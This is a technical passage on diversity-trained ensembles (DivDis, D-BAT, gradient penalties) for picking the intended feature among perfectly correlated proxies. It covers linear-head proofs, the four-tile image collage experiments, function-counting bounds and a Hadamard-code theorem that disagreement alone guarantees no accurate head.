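Lee and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on the three-dimensional task mentioned earlier, using two, three and five heads. The DivDis heads were much closer to pure than the independently trained models, which were evenly mixed.

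New random starting points do not help when the heads are linear. The classification loss is convex, so the average of several weight vectors never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. If the features are interchangeable in the training data, swapping two of them also leaves the loss unchanged. Averaging a weight vector that favours one feature with its swapped versions therefore gives all features equal weight without raising the loss. Among weight vectors of limited length, the one with equal weights has the lowest loss, and every run moves towards it.

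The angle formula gives the error from this mixing. A weight vector of length 1 that weights d features equally has a weight of 1/√d on each, which is also the cosine of its angle to each pure head. Its error against any one feature is therefore arccos(1/√d) / 180.

| Features weighted equally | Angle to each pure head | Error against each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.0° | 25% |
| 3 | 54.7° | 30% |
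| 10 | 71.6° | 40% |
| 100 | 84.3° | 47% |

Training more such heads independently leaves the coverage error where it was, since they are all nearly the same classifier.

Mixing can also cause a large error when every proxy has a small weight. A head with a weight of 1 on the intended feature and 0.1 on a single proxy is 5.7 degrees from the pure head and has an error of 3.2%. If it puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 99 proxies, the angle is 44.9 degrees and the error is 25%.

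### When independent heads must be pure

If the designers intended a single feature, they don't need to cover every weighted mix. An ensemble of d heads is enough if each head uses a different feature. The diversity loss guarantees this outcome under the following assumptions:

1. Every head is a linear classifier on the same d features.
2. In training, every feature has the sign that matches the label (positive for 1, negative for 0), and the features take all combinations of magnitudes.
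3. Every head fits the training data without error.
4. The target distribution is rotationally symmetric.
5. Every pair of heads has zero mutual information on the target distribution.
6. There are exactly d heads.

The proof has three steps. First, no head can have a negative weight. A head with a negative weight on some feature would misclassify training inputs with label 1 in which that feature is large and the others are small. Assumption 2 ensures that such inputs occur.

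Second, independent heads have weight vectors at right angles. Each head outputs 1 on half the target inputs, so two heads are independent exactly when they disagree on half of them. By the angle formula this happens at 90 degrees, where the dot product of the two weight vectors is zero:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d = 0.

Third, no weight is negative, so no term in this sum is negative, and the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. For each feature, at least one of the two heads must have a weight of zero, so the heads share no feature. Each of the d heads must have at least one feature of its own, and there are only d features, so each head has exactly one. The ensemble therefore consists of the d pure heads, and its coverage error is zero whichever feature the designers intended.

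### How much each assumption matters

The requirement that features take all magnitudes in training affects which classifiers fit the data. Suppose there are two features, each always between 1 and 2 in absolute value. A head with weights 1 and −0.4 then fits the training data, because even in the worst case 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 is positive. The arc of consistent classifiers widens from 90 to 143 degrees and contains a range of pairs at right angles. In the worst of these pairs, the best head for A and the best head for B each have an error of 14.8%. A finite training set always leaves some gap of this kind, though it may be small.

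Training also cannot achieve exact independence, and the loss changes little near its minimum. Two consistent heads 81 degrees apart disagree on 45% of the target inputs instead of 50%. Their mutual information is only 0.007 bits, yet one of them may be 9 degrees from the pure head it should match, which is an error of 5%.

The conclusion also holds without rotational symmetry if the features are independent of one another on the target distribution, as they are in Lee and colleagues' square. A head with no negative weights is *monotone*, meaning that raising a feature never changes its output from 1 to 0. If two monotone heads both depend on A, a high value of A makes each more likely to output 1, which makes their outputs positively correlated. Every other feature either adds to this correlation or has no effect on it, so two independent heads cannot share a feature. This is a case of Harris's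 inequality, a standard result in probability. If the features are anti-correlated on the target distribution, the argument fails and mixed heads can be independent.

This version of the argument also works for any monotone heads, linear or not. In the earlier example of three mixed binary heads with zero loss, H₂ is not monotone, because it outputs 1 for a cow on sand under a clear sky and 0 for the same cow under a cloudy one. The argument therefore doesn't apply to it. The training data force linear heads to be monotone, but they don't force a neural network to be.

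*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) proposes a different diversity objective, which makes the weight vectors orthogonal directly. Its penalty is based on each model's input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Two models' gradients are orthogonal exactly when their outputs are independent under small Gaussian perturbations of the input. A linear head's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same for every input. Because the noise is rotationally symmetric, the penalty makes the weight vectors orthogonal for any target distribution. Combined with the first and third steps of the proof, this again yields the pure heads.

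### Too few heads, too many heads and mixed intentions

With fewer heads than features, zero loss still means that no two heads share a feature, but one head can now use several. With three features and two heads, the loss is zero if one head uses only A and the other only B, and both heads are then wrong about C 50% of the time. The loss is also zero if one head uses only A and the other weights B and C equally, in which case the second head is wrong about each of its two features 25% of the time. If two heads divide ten features evenly, with equal weights, each head is wrong about each of its features 35% of the time.

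With more heads than features, zero loss is impossible because d dimensions can contain at most d vectors at right angles to each other. For two features, the best arrangement still includes both pure heads, since moving the outermost heads towards the ends of the arc reduces their mutual information with all the others. A third head is best placed at 45 degrees, which gives a total loss of 0.38 bits. For any number of features d, if d heads are already pure, the loss is lowest when the next head weights all features equally. This is because the mutual information with each pure head is a convex function of the squared weight on that feature, and the squared weights sum to 1. The extra head is the same mix that ordinary training finds.

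The designers may have wanted this mix. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from ten symptoms of similar importance is using a weighted mix, and no single symptom is the intended rule. Under the six assumptions above, the diverse ensemble would consist of ten heads with one symptom each, and the best of them would have an error of 40%. A single model with ordinary training would do better than any of them. An eleventh head would fix this case, but an uneven mix could still be far from all eleven. The guarantee therefore depends on a seventh assumption, that the intended hypothesis uses only one of the features.

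Whether a head is pure also depends on what counts as a feature. In the toy tasks, the features are the coordinates of the input. A photograph has no coordinate for "cow", and a linear head on a neural network uses the features the network has learned. If one of those features already mixes the animal with the background, a head that uses only that feature will mix them too, even though it is pure with respect to the network's features.

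### How many labelings linear heads can produce

On a finite pool, one can count the hypotheses instead of measuring angles. With two features, as the weight vector turns through the 90-degree arc, the classifier's label for each conflict case changes exactly once, and its labels for other inputs never change. If a pool has ten conflict cases in different directions, consistent linear classifiers can therefore label it in only 11 ways, and 11 well-placed heads would cover them all. An unrestricted learner could label the same ten cases in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways.

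Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count S(n, d) of the ways linear classifiers through the origin can label n points in d dimensions. People usually cite his 1965 journal article for this result. The points must be in *general position*, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. The proof adds one point at a time, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines a short version.

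Every labeling of the first n points extends to the new point in either one way or two. It extends in two ways exactly when some boundary separates the first n points correctly and also passes through the new one, because tilting that boundary slightly gives the new point either label. The requirement that the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so S(n, d − 1) labelings extend in two ways. This gives

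S(n + 1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d − 1).

A single point has two labelings, and repeated use of the rule leads to

S(n, d) = 2 [ C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1) ],

where C(n − 1, i) is a binomial coefficient. For 100 points in 10 dimensions, the result is about 3.8 × 10¹². The number of all possible labelings is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so linear classifiers can produce roughly one in every 3 × 10¹⁷. The count includes labelings that contradict the training data, which makes it an upper limit on the number of consistent ones.

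Boundaries that don't have to pass through the origin have one more adjustable number. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the sum then has at most one more term, which raises the limit in this example to 3.5 × 10¹³.

Real data usually allow fewer labelings than Cover's formula suggests. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. If 100 points in 10 dimensions lie in a three-dimensional subspace and are in general position within it, the number of labelings falls from 3.8 trillion to 9,902. Coverage therefore depends on the number of dimensions that the target inputs occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of features.

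The restriction also disappears if the learner has enough dimensions. When n is no larger than d, Cover's formula gives 2ⁿ, so linear classifiers can produce every labeling. A linear head on a network with thousands of internal features may be able to produce almost every labeling of a small pool, although a large training set would rule some of them out. Curved boundaries have a similar effect, and Cover's count applies to them if products of features are treated as additional features. A quadratic boundary in 10 dimensions has 66 coefficients, and by his formula such boundaries can produce about 99.9% of all labelings of 100 points.

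Cover also asks when the training data determine the label of a new point. He calls the point *ambiguous* if two classifiers that fit the data label it differently. By the same argument as before, a share S(n, d − 1) / S(n, d) of the labelings leaves the new point ambiguous. In 10 dimensions, this share is 65% after 20 training points, 9.8% after 100 and 0.9% after 1,000. More training data therefore slowly remove the ambiguity when the points are in general position and the labels are random.

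When features are perfectly correlated, however, they match in sign on every training input, no matter how many there are. The conflict cases, where the signs differ, stay ambiguous because the pure heads disagree on them. On a rotationally symmetric target, conflict cases make up 50% of inputs for two features, 75% for three and 99.8% for ten.

### Regression models that may not share variables

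Mutual information separates heads through their outputs, and they use different features as a result. Some statistical methods impose the difference in features directly. *Objective-Driven Ensembles* (Christidis, Van Aelst and Zamar, 2026) analyses groups of linear regression models that are trained together, with limits on how many variables each sub-model may use and how many sub-models may share a variable. These limits do not require an unlabelled pool, and in the strictest case no two sub-models share a variable.

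In their main example, the outcome is Y = βX₁ + noise, where the noise has variance σ². A second variable, X₂, has no effect on Y but happens to be almost perfectly correlated with X₁ in the training sample. On new data, X₁ and X₂ are independent.

A single model that may use only one variable picks the one that fits better. If r is the correlation in the training sample and n is the sample size, the probability that it picks the near-copy is

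Φ( −β √( n(1 − r) / (2σ²) ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 30 and β = σ = 1, this is 11% at a correlation of 0.9 and 35% at 0.99, and it approaches 50% as the correlation approaches 1. A model that picks X₁ has an expected squared error of σ² on new data, while one that picks X₂ has σ² + 2β².

If two sub-models use one variable each and cannot share, one must use X₁ and the other X₂. The ensemble therefore always contains the right model, even though the training data give almost no reason to prefer it. Christidis and colleagues average the two sub-models, which gives an error of σ² + β²/2, compared with an average of σ² + β² for the single model. Using a few labels from new data to select the right sub-model would reduce the error to σ².

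The guarantee relies on the constraint closely matching the problem, with two candidates, two sub-models and one variable in the intended rule. A simulation in the same paper departs from this setup, with eight variables, six of which affect the outcome, and 30 training observations. Variables that are strongly correlated in training are almost uncorrelated in the test data. Christidis and colleagues fitted all 255 possible single models and all 3,025 ways to divide variables between two sub-models. At the highest training correlation, the best single model had an error of 1.936 and the best split had an error of 1.257, on a scale where 1 is the minimum. More than 68% of the splits did better than the best single model.

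These figures compare averages of two sub-models with single models, so they don't measure whether one of the sub-models is right. In the best split, one sub-model used two of the true variables, the other used three more, and the sixth was missing from both, so neither could be the intended rule. This is unavoidable when sub-models can't share variables, the rule requires several, and every sub-model must have some of them. Christidis and colleagues identified the best split by its test error, so the result shows what a good split can achieve, not that training would find it.

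The larger benchmark has 500 variables, 50 observations and five sub-models. With one fitting method, the sub-models had an average error of 2.194, while averaging their predictions gave an error of 1.658. Developers who had to select one sub-model would lose most of that benefit.

Now suppose that near-copies outnumber sub-models, with nine near-copies of the true variable and two sub-models that use one variable each. If all ten variables are almost perfectly correlated in training, noise determines which two fit best. By symmetry, the true variable is one of them only 20% of the time. In general, G such sub-models include the true variable with probability G/(k + 1) when there are k near-copies and G is at most k + 1.

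Larger sub-models don't solve the problem. Two sub-models with five variables each could cover all ten, so one of them would certainly include the true variable, but with four near-copies. If that sub-model weighted its five variables equally, its error on new data would be σ² + 0.8β². Ignoring all ten variables and always predicting the average would give an error of σ² + β², which is only slightly worse.

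Ten sub-models with one variable each would restore the guarantee. As long as the intended rule uses a single variable, the number of sub-models only has to grow in proportion to the number of near-copies, but developers would have to know roughly how many near-copies there are. The benchmark with 500 variables doesn't test this case. Its variables form 20 blocks of 25, with strong correlations only inside each block. The 100 variables that affect the outcome fill four blocks, so none of them is strongly correlated with a variable that is merely a proxy.

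## The four-image collage experiments

In the linear examples, the features are coordinates of the input, so it is easy to tell which one a head uses. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, built an image dataset that keeps this advantage. Each input is a collage of four small greyscale pictures in a two-by-two grid. Each picture, or tile, comes from a different public dataset:

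- MNIST, a handwritten 0 or 1
- SVHN, a 0 or 1 photographed from a house number
- Fashion-MNIST, a pullover or a coat
- CIFAR-10, a car or a truck

In the 51,200 training collages, each of the four tiles predicts the label perfectly. Label 0 always comes with two zeros, a pullover and a car, and label 1 with two ones, a coat and a truck. A rule based on any single tile fits these labels, and so do many rules that combine tiles.

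### Scoring each tile as the intended feature

The dataset has four test sets of 10,240 collages. In each test set, one tile determines the label and the other three show one of their two classes at random. Choosing a test set therefore means deciding, after training, which feature the designers intended. A head that uses only one of the other tiles scores 50%. For each test set, Teney and colleagues report the accuracy of the best head, as if an oracle had selected it, so the coverage error is 100% minus this accuracy. Each ensemble has four coverage errors, one for each feature the designers could have intended.

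Some of this error comes from the small networks and low-resolution tiles (8 × 8 pixels after downsampling) rather than from ambiguity. To measure this part of the error, Teney and colleagues trained the same kind of network on collages in which only one tile predicted the label. Its accuracy was 99.7% on MNIST, 89.7% on SVHN, 77.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 68.7% on CIFAR. These figures serve as upper limits for the ensembles' accuracy.

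The four scores also show whether a head is pure. A head that recognized every tile perfectly and took a majority vote, breaking ties at random, would score about 69% on every test set. The correlation between a head's output and a tile's class is twice the head's accuracy on that tile minus 1. Because the four classes vary independently, the squares of the four correlations cannot add up to more than 1. A head with 98% accuracy on one tile can therefore score at most 64% on any other.

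### Penalizing aligned gradients

Networks trained in the ordinary way learn to use only the easiest tile. Among 32 networks with different random starting points, the best scored 99.7% on MNIST and no more than 51.2% on any other tile. Teney and colleagues wanted the networks to use different parts of the image.

1. Create several networks with the same architecture and different random weights.
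2. Give every network the same batch of training collages and compute its classification loss.
3. Compute the input gradient of each network's top score for each collage. Here the gradient has 256 entries, one per pixel.
4. For each pair of networks, multiply the two gradients pixel by pixel and add up the products. The sum is large when both networks respond to the same pixels in the same way, and zero when the gradients are orthogonal.
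5. Add these sums to the classification losses, multiplied by a weight λ, and update all the networks together.

The full loss is

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₓ ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x),

where L is the classification loss and x runs over the training inputs. The reason for using gradients comes from a first-order approximation. Near a training input x₀, a network's output is roughly

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇f(x₀).

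All the networks fit the training data, so they give nearly the same output f(x₀) at a training input x₀. If their gradients at x₀ differ, their predictions diverge as x moves away from x₀. Unlike DivDis and D-BAT, this method does not require a pool of unlabelled data.

The penalty operates on pixels, but the features of interest are tiles. The MNIST tile has 64 pixels, so 64 networks could each depend on a different pixel of the same handwritten digit and still have orthogonal gradients. For linear classifiers, it was enough to have as many independent heads as features, but if each pixel counts as a feature, a collage has 256 features instead of four.

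This is one reason to train many networks. Another is that even in a large ensemble, more of the networks relied on the easier MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tiles than on the other two. Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 networks at once, which a laptop can handle. They also tried training the networks one after another, as D-BAT does, but each new network relied on another pixel of the MNIST digit, and none used a different tile.

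### Results for 8 to 96 networks

The table shows the accuracy of the best network on each test set, averaged over five runs.

| Networks | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, ordinary training | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 16, gradient penalty | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 32, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
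| 64, gradient penalty | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| 96, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ceiling | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Adding the penalty produces ensembles that include networks that read each of the four tiles. Using more networks helps most with the two hardest tiles, but the gains level off. Going from 32 to 96 networks adds only 0.6 points on CIFAR, and the best network is still 7 points below the ceiling. The dip on SVHN with 16 networks is probably noise, as the standard deviation between runs was 10.3 points.

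Each network also relies mostly on one tile. In an ensemble of 32, the best SVHN network scored 79.3% on SVHN and within two points of chance on MNIST and CIFAR. The best CIFAR network relied less exclusively on its own tile, scoring 56.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Reliance on other tiles therefore explains little of the gap on SVHN. More likely, the networks have to split a tile's useful pixels among themselves. Teney and colleagues warn that each network may implement only part of the right solution if there are too many networks, and that one network may combine the right feature with a proxy if there are too few. They do not guarantee that any particular number will work.

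Scores on CIFAR are also low because the classification loss works against the diversity penalty. In the source data the CIFAR tile always matches the label, but a network that reads only this tile would, even at the ceiling, be right on about 69% of new source collages. It is therefore not a consistent predictor, although the rule it approximates fits the labels perfectly. The classification loss favours a network that also uses a few pixels from the MNIST digit.

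### DivDis with two and four heads

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the same task. Their unlabelled pool contained collages with all combinations of tiles, which the gradient method does not use. They also reran the gradient method with their own code, on the original 16 × 16 collages and on a 32 × 32 version that preserves more detail.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
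| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, original figures | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, rerun | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, 32 × 32 | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads, 32 × 32 | 97.6% | 63.9% | 61.8% | 51.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads, 32 × 32 | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

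Lee and colleagues conclude that four DivDis heads are competitive with up to 16 separate networks. The original figures support this for three of the tiles, but in the rerun the 16 networks did much better than DivDis on SVHN and beat it by 7.4 points on CIFAR. DivDis has far fewer parameters (3,496 against 54,304) because its heads share every layer except the last.

If the designers intended the CIFAR tile, the best of four DivDis heads barely learns it, scoring 3.4 points above chance out of a possible 18.7. The ensemble had as many heads as tiles, and the tiles varied independently in the pool, so heads that each used a different tile would have had the lowest possible diversity loss.

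On the larger collages, the gradient method found only MNIST, with either 8 or 16 networks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the method's sensitivity to the number of input dimensions. The MNIST tile now has 256 pixels, four times as many as before, which gives the networks more ways to differ while still relying only on the digit. DivDis compares outputs instead of gradients, and its scores hardly changed.

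The gradient method also failed when the networks shared most of their weights. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) explains that this can happen because shared layers can copy one feature into several internal channels. Heads that read different channels then have orthogonal gradients even though they use the same feature.

### When nobody knows the number of features

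Lee and colleagues say that DivDis needs the correct number of heads, and that two heads do worse here because the dataset has four features. With two heads, the one that scores 98.1% on MNIST can't score above 64% on another tile, so the 66.5% on SVHN must come from the other head. That head may also have produced the 62.5% on Fashion-MNIST by relying on both tiles. Or it may have learned SVHN in some runs and Fashion-MNIST in others.

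Lee and colleagues knew the right number of heads here because Teney and colleagues had put four tiles in each image. Developers with ordinary photographs don't know the right number and can't learn it from the source data. If they choose too few heads, the intended feature may be missing, as in the binary case. Lee and colleagues did not report collage results for more than four heads, so these experiments don't show whether extra DivDis heads would have found the CIFAR tile.

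### Gradients that follow realistic changes

*Predicting is not Understanding* limits the directions in which gradients may point, to stop networks from treating each pixel as a separate feature. Many pixels change together in real images, as when a 0 becomes a 1, so the set of realistic images has far fewer dimensions than the set of all possible pixel values. Teney and colleagues estimate from the distances between neighbouring images that the set of collages has about 24 dimensions.

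They first train a model of realistic images on unlabelled collages. For each gradient, this model gives the nearest direction that corresponds to a realistic change. The loss then includes the squared distance between the gradient and that direction:

‖ proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x) ‖².

A network that depends on a single pixel receives a large penalty because no realistic change affects only that pixel. At most about 24 networks can have gradients that are both realistic and orthogonal.

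After this stage, Teney and colleagues drop both penalties and fine-tune each network on its own part of every image. They assign each pixel to the network whose gradient is largest there, and replace it with a random value in the other networks' inputs. The networks can then no longer use one another's tiles, much as the regression sub-models in the linear case could not share variables.

This version uses slightly different image processing, so its ceilings also differ a little.

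| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty only, 128 networks | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| With realistic gradients, 8 networks | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| With realistic gradients and fine-tuning, 8 networks | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Ceiling | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Eight networks now come close to the ceiling on all four tiles, including CIFAR. Most of the improvement on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR comes from fine-tuning, which fits the explanation that networks assigned to hard tiles otherwise rely partly on easy ones. The exact number of networks also matters less, since anything from 4 to 24 worked well. Accuracy fell beyond 24, as expected from the estimated dimension.

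This success depended on unlabelled collages from both the training and test sets, which covered every combination of tiles. With only the training collages, the model of realistic images would have no examples of one tile changing class while the others stayed the same, which is the kind of change that separates the four rules. The fine-tuning step also assumes that the intended rule does not need the pixels assigned to other networks. The estimate of 24, six times the number of tiles, is only an upper limit.

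The basic method's results also vary between implementations. With the plain gradient penalty and eight networks, the best SVHN score was 82.1% in the 2021 experiments, 70.0% in Lee and colleagues' rerun and 53.5% in the 2022 experiments. The 2022 experiments used different image processing, which may explain part of the drop.

Gains are smaller and more variable on real data. The 2021 method raised the accuracy of the best of 64 networks from 64.9% to 67.1% on photographs of people doing one of six activities, where the background predicts the activity in training. On the Camelyon17 benchmark, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from hospitals absent from training, the 2022 method raised the best accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5% with features from one pretrained network, but by less than one point with features from another. The classifier that did best at one new hospital was usually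 not the best at another, whereas a classifier that had learned to recognize tumours should do well at both.

### Larger ensembles and a definition of rich features

Later work made diverse ensembles much larger. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained up to 50 heads on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. They used the D-BAT penalty on one random pair of heads at a time, so the cost no longer grows with the square of the number of heads. They also did without an unlabelled pool. Their heads disagree on hard training images instead, and the weight of each image is

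its loss / (average loss in the batch)²,

where the loss is that of the whole ensemble. An image with twice the loss of another gets twice the weight, and the weights as a whole grow as the ensemble improves.

Averaging 50 heads gave 53.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings and other renditions, compared with 44.7% for a single model. But when an oracle picked the best single head, the method was only on par with the best baselines. With five heads, independently trained models with varied settings did better than the diversity methods. These results don't directly measure coverage, because ImageNet has no known intended feature to score against, but they give no sign that more diversity improved the best head.

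Rubinstein and colleagues also show that too much disagreement can make an ensemble inaccurate. In one ensemble tuned to detect unusual images, all five heads gave different answers on practically every ordinary validation image, and the ensemble's accuracy on those images was 1.0%. Disagreement on training images conflicts directly with fitting them, so a strong enough penalty produces heads that are no longer consistent predictors. The approach would also be of little use on the collages, because no training collage has tiles that point to different labels.

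*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a formal definition of learning more of the predictive features. A feature is any function that turns an input into a number. It is *informative* if the best linear classifier that uses it alone has a training loss of at most δ. Let S(Φ) be the set of informative features that a network Φ has learned, ignoring duplicates. Then Φ₁ is *richer* than Φ₂ if S(Φ₁) contains everything in S(Φ₂) and more.

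This definition has two problems when applied to the collages. For networks as small as those in the experiments, the CIFAR tile counts as informative only if δ is loose enough to admit a classifier that is right about 69% of the time. More importantly, Leng and colleagues treat a network that learns a weighted combination of informative features as having learned every feature in it, because they believe later training could separate them. A single network that mixes all four tiles would then be as rich as four networks that each read one. The two differ greatly in coverage, because the mixed network may be wrong about a third of the time whichever tile the designers intended.

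Leng and colleagues also prove a limit on FeAT, an earlier method for finding new features in the training examples a network gets wrong. If the first network's training loss is low enough, too little error remains to learn from, and FeAT reduces to ordinary training. The collages come close to this case because the MNIST digit alone gives 99.7% accuracy.

The paper's own method trains several networks with a diversity loss on their internal features and joins those features into one list. A second stage trains a simple classifier on the list, using data from several environments to find features that remain reliable across them. No single network has to be the intended predictor, as long as the list contains the features that predictor needs. But the second stage only works if the proxies predict the label better in some environments than in others, and there is no such difference when the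 four tiles are perfectly matched.

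## A proof that disagreement is not enough, and its test on photographs

In the collage experiments, the best head was usually better in larger ensembles, but nothing guaranteed that any particular number of heads would be enough. Benoit and colleagues (ICLR 2024) prove that pairwise disagreement alone cannot provide such a guarantee. An ensemble can have almost twice as many heads as there are target inputs, with every pair disagreeing on at least half of those inputs, and still contain no head that does better than chance. They also trained ensembles on photographs to find out what the success of these methods depends on.

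### The theorem

The theorem concerns N target inputs, each with two possible labels. A head's accuracy is the share of these inputs that it labels as intended, and the agreement between two heads is the share that they label the same way. An ensemble counts as diverse if no two heads agree on more than half the inputs. The ideal pairs of both DivDis and D-BAT meet this condition.

The hypothesis class must be large enough that a head can fit the training data and still label the N target inputs in any way, which Benoit and colleagues assume is true of neural networks. With q possible labels, there are then q^N labelings to cover. Ten photographs and 65 categories allow more than 10¹⁸ labelings.

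The theorem states that, for any intended labeling, there is a diverse ensemble of 2N − 1 heads in which no head is more than 50% accurate.

### The proof

The proof uses the Hadamard code, an error-correcting code of 2N strings of N bits in which any two strings differ in at least N/2 positions. Each string is a labeling of the N inputs.

1. Choose any string in the code and find the positions where it differs from the intended labeling.
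2. Flip the bits at those positions in every string. The chosen string is now the intended labeling.
3. The flips leave all distances unchanged. If two strings had the same bit at some position, they still do, and if their bits differed, they still differ.
4. Remove the intended labeling. The other 2N − 1 strings each differ from it on at least half the inputs, so none has an accuracy above 50%. They also differ from one another on at least half the inputs, so the ensemble is diverse.

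When N is a power of two, the code can be built by repeated doubling, starting from the strings 0 and 1. Each round turns every string into two longer ones, the string written twice and the string followed by its opposite. Two rounds give the eight strings for N = 4. If the four target photographs show a camel and then three cows, the intended labeling is 0111. The first string in the code, 0000, differs from it in the last three positions, so the proof flips those three bits in every string of the code.

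| Original string | After the flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0111 | 100% (the intended labeling) |
| 0101 | 0010 | 50% |
| 0011 | 0100 | 50% |
| 0110 | 0001 | 50% |
| 1111 | 1000 | 0% |
| 1010 | 1101 | 50% |
| 1100 | 1011 | 50% |
| 1001 | 1110 | 50% |

The last seven rows are the theorem's ensemble. This ensemble is bad, but the theorem doesn't imply that all diverse ensembles are. If the intended labeling replaces any of the seven heads, the new ensemble has a coverage error of zero and still meets the same limit on pairwise agreement, so that limit doesn't distinguish the two ensembles.

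Benoit and colleagues do not mention that the code exists only for some values of N. Above 2, N must be a multiple of four, and mathematicians have not proved that every multiple of four works. This matters little in practice. For example, deleting one position from the code for 100 inputs gives a code for 99 in which no agreement or accuracy exceeds 50/99, or 50.5%.

A limit on agreement also differs slightly from the DivDis loss, which requires independence and balanced labels. But if the intended labeling splits 100 inputs evenly, a similar construction satisfies the full loss. It starts with a code that contains the all-0 string and in which every string except the all-0 and all-1 strings has exactly fifty 1s. Reordering the inputs turns one of these balanced strings into the intended labeling. Removing that string, its opposite and the two constant strings, then keeping one string from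 each remaining pair of opposites, leaves 98 heads. These heads are balanced and pairwise independent, so their diversity loss is zero, but each has an accuracy of exactly 50%.

Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for more than two labels when the number of labels q is prime and N is a power of q. In that case, there are qN − 1 heads such that no two agree on more than 1/q of the inputs and none has an accuracy above 1/q. For example, with five labels and 625 inputs, 3,124 heads can all have an accuracy of 20% or less.

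### One hundred orthogonal labelings

The theorem's ensemble depends on the intended labeling, so the theorem leaves open what a fixed ensemble can guarantee when the intended labeling could be anything. With the two labels written as +1 and −1, two labelings are *orthogonal* if multiplying their labels on each input and summing the results gives zero, which happens when they agree on exactly half the inputs. Taking one string from each pair of opposites in the Hadamard code gives n mutually orthogonal labelings of n points.

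It is possible that none of these n heads is more than 50% accurate. If the intended labeling is the complement of one head, that head has an accuracy of 0% and all the others have exactly 50%.

Adding the n complements helps slightly. Let sᵢ be the accuracy of head i. Its correlation with the intended labeling is 2sᵢ − 1. The n orthogonal labelings act as perpendicular axes in a space of n dimensions, so by Pythagoras's theorem

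Σᵢ (2sᵢ − 1)² = 1.

At least one of the n squares must be 1/n or more, so at least one head has a correlation of 1/√n or more with the intended labeling, in one direction or the other. If the correlation is negative, that head's complement has the same correlation with a positive sign. The best of the 2n heads therefore has an accuracy of at least

1/2 + 1/(2√n).

For 100 points, the best head is guaranteed an accuracy of at least 55%. A single head and its complement already guarantee 50%, because their accuracies add up to 100%, so the other 198 heads raise the guarantee by only five percentage points. For 10,000 points, 20,000 heads guarantee 50.5%.

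### How many heads would be enough

A different choice of heads could do better, but a counting argument limits how much. Suppose the designers want at least one head to have an error of at most *a*, with *a* below one half, whatever the intended labeling is. Each head has an error that low only for labelings that differ from it on at most *a*·*n* of the *n* points. If V is the number of such labelings per head, then covering all 2ⁿ possible labelings takes at least 2ⁿ/V heads.

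To bound V, imagine flipping each of a head's n labels independently with probability *a*. Any particular result with i flips has probability aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, which is smallest when i is largest. Each of the V labelings therefore has a probability of at least

a^(an) (1 − a)^((1 − a)n) = 2^(−nH(a)),

where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the binary entropy. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so V is at most 2^(nH(a)), and the number of heads is at least

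2^(n(1 − H(a))).

| Permitted error (a) | H(a) | Minimum number of heads for 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.971 | 8 |
| 25% | 0.811 | about 5 × 10⁵ |
| 10% | 0.469 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 5% | 0.286 | about 3 × 10²¹ |

Doubling the number of points squares these numbers. The bound also understates the minimum, because it overestimates V. An exact count raises the minimum at 25% error to about 3.5 million heads.

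Even if developers could train 10¹⁶ heads, they would have to label more than half of the 100 points in the pool to be sure of choosing a head with 90% accuracy on them. Each label answers a yes-or-no question, so with m labels the developers could end up choosing at most 2^m different heads. For every possible labeling of the pool, one of those heads must be at least 90% accurate, which requires at least 10¹⁶ heads. So 2^m must be at least 10¹⁶, and m must be at least 54.

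*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a related problem for inputs outside the pool. If there are n possible inputs and k labels, k^(n − m) functions fit m labelled points. If someone draws these functions at random until one does well on a test sample, its outputs are still random on every input outside the training and test samples. Without a preference for some functions over others, success on the test sample is no evidence of success on those other inputs.

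### Which heads networks learn

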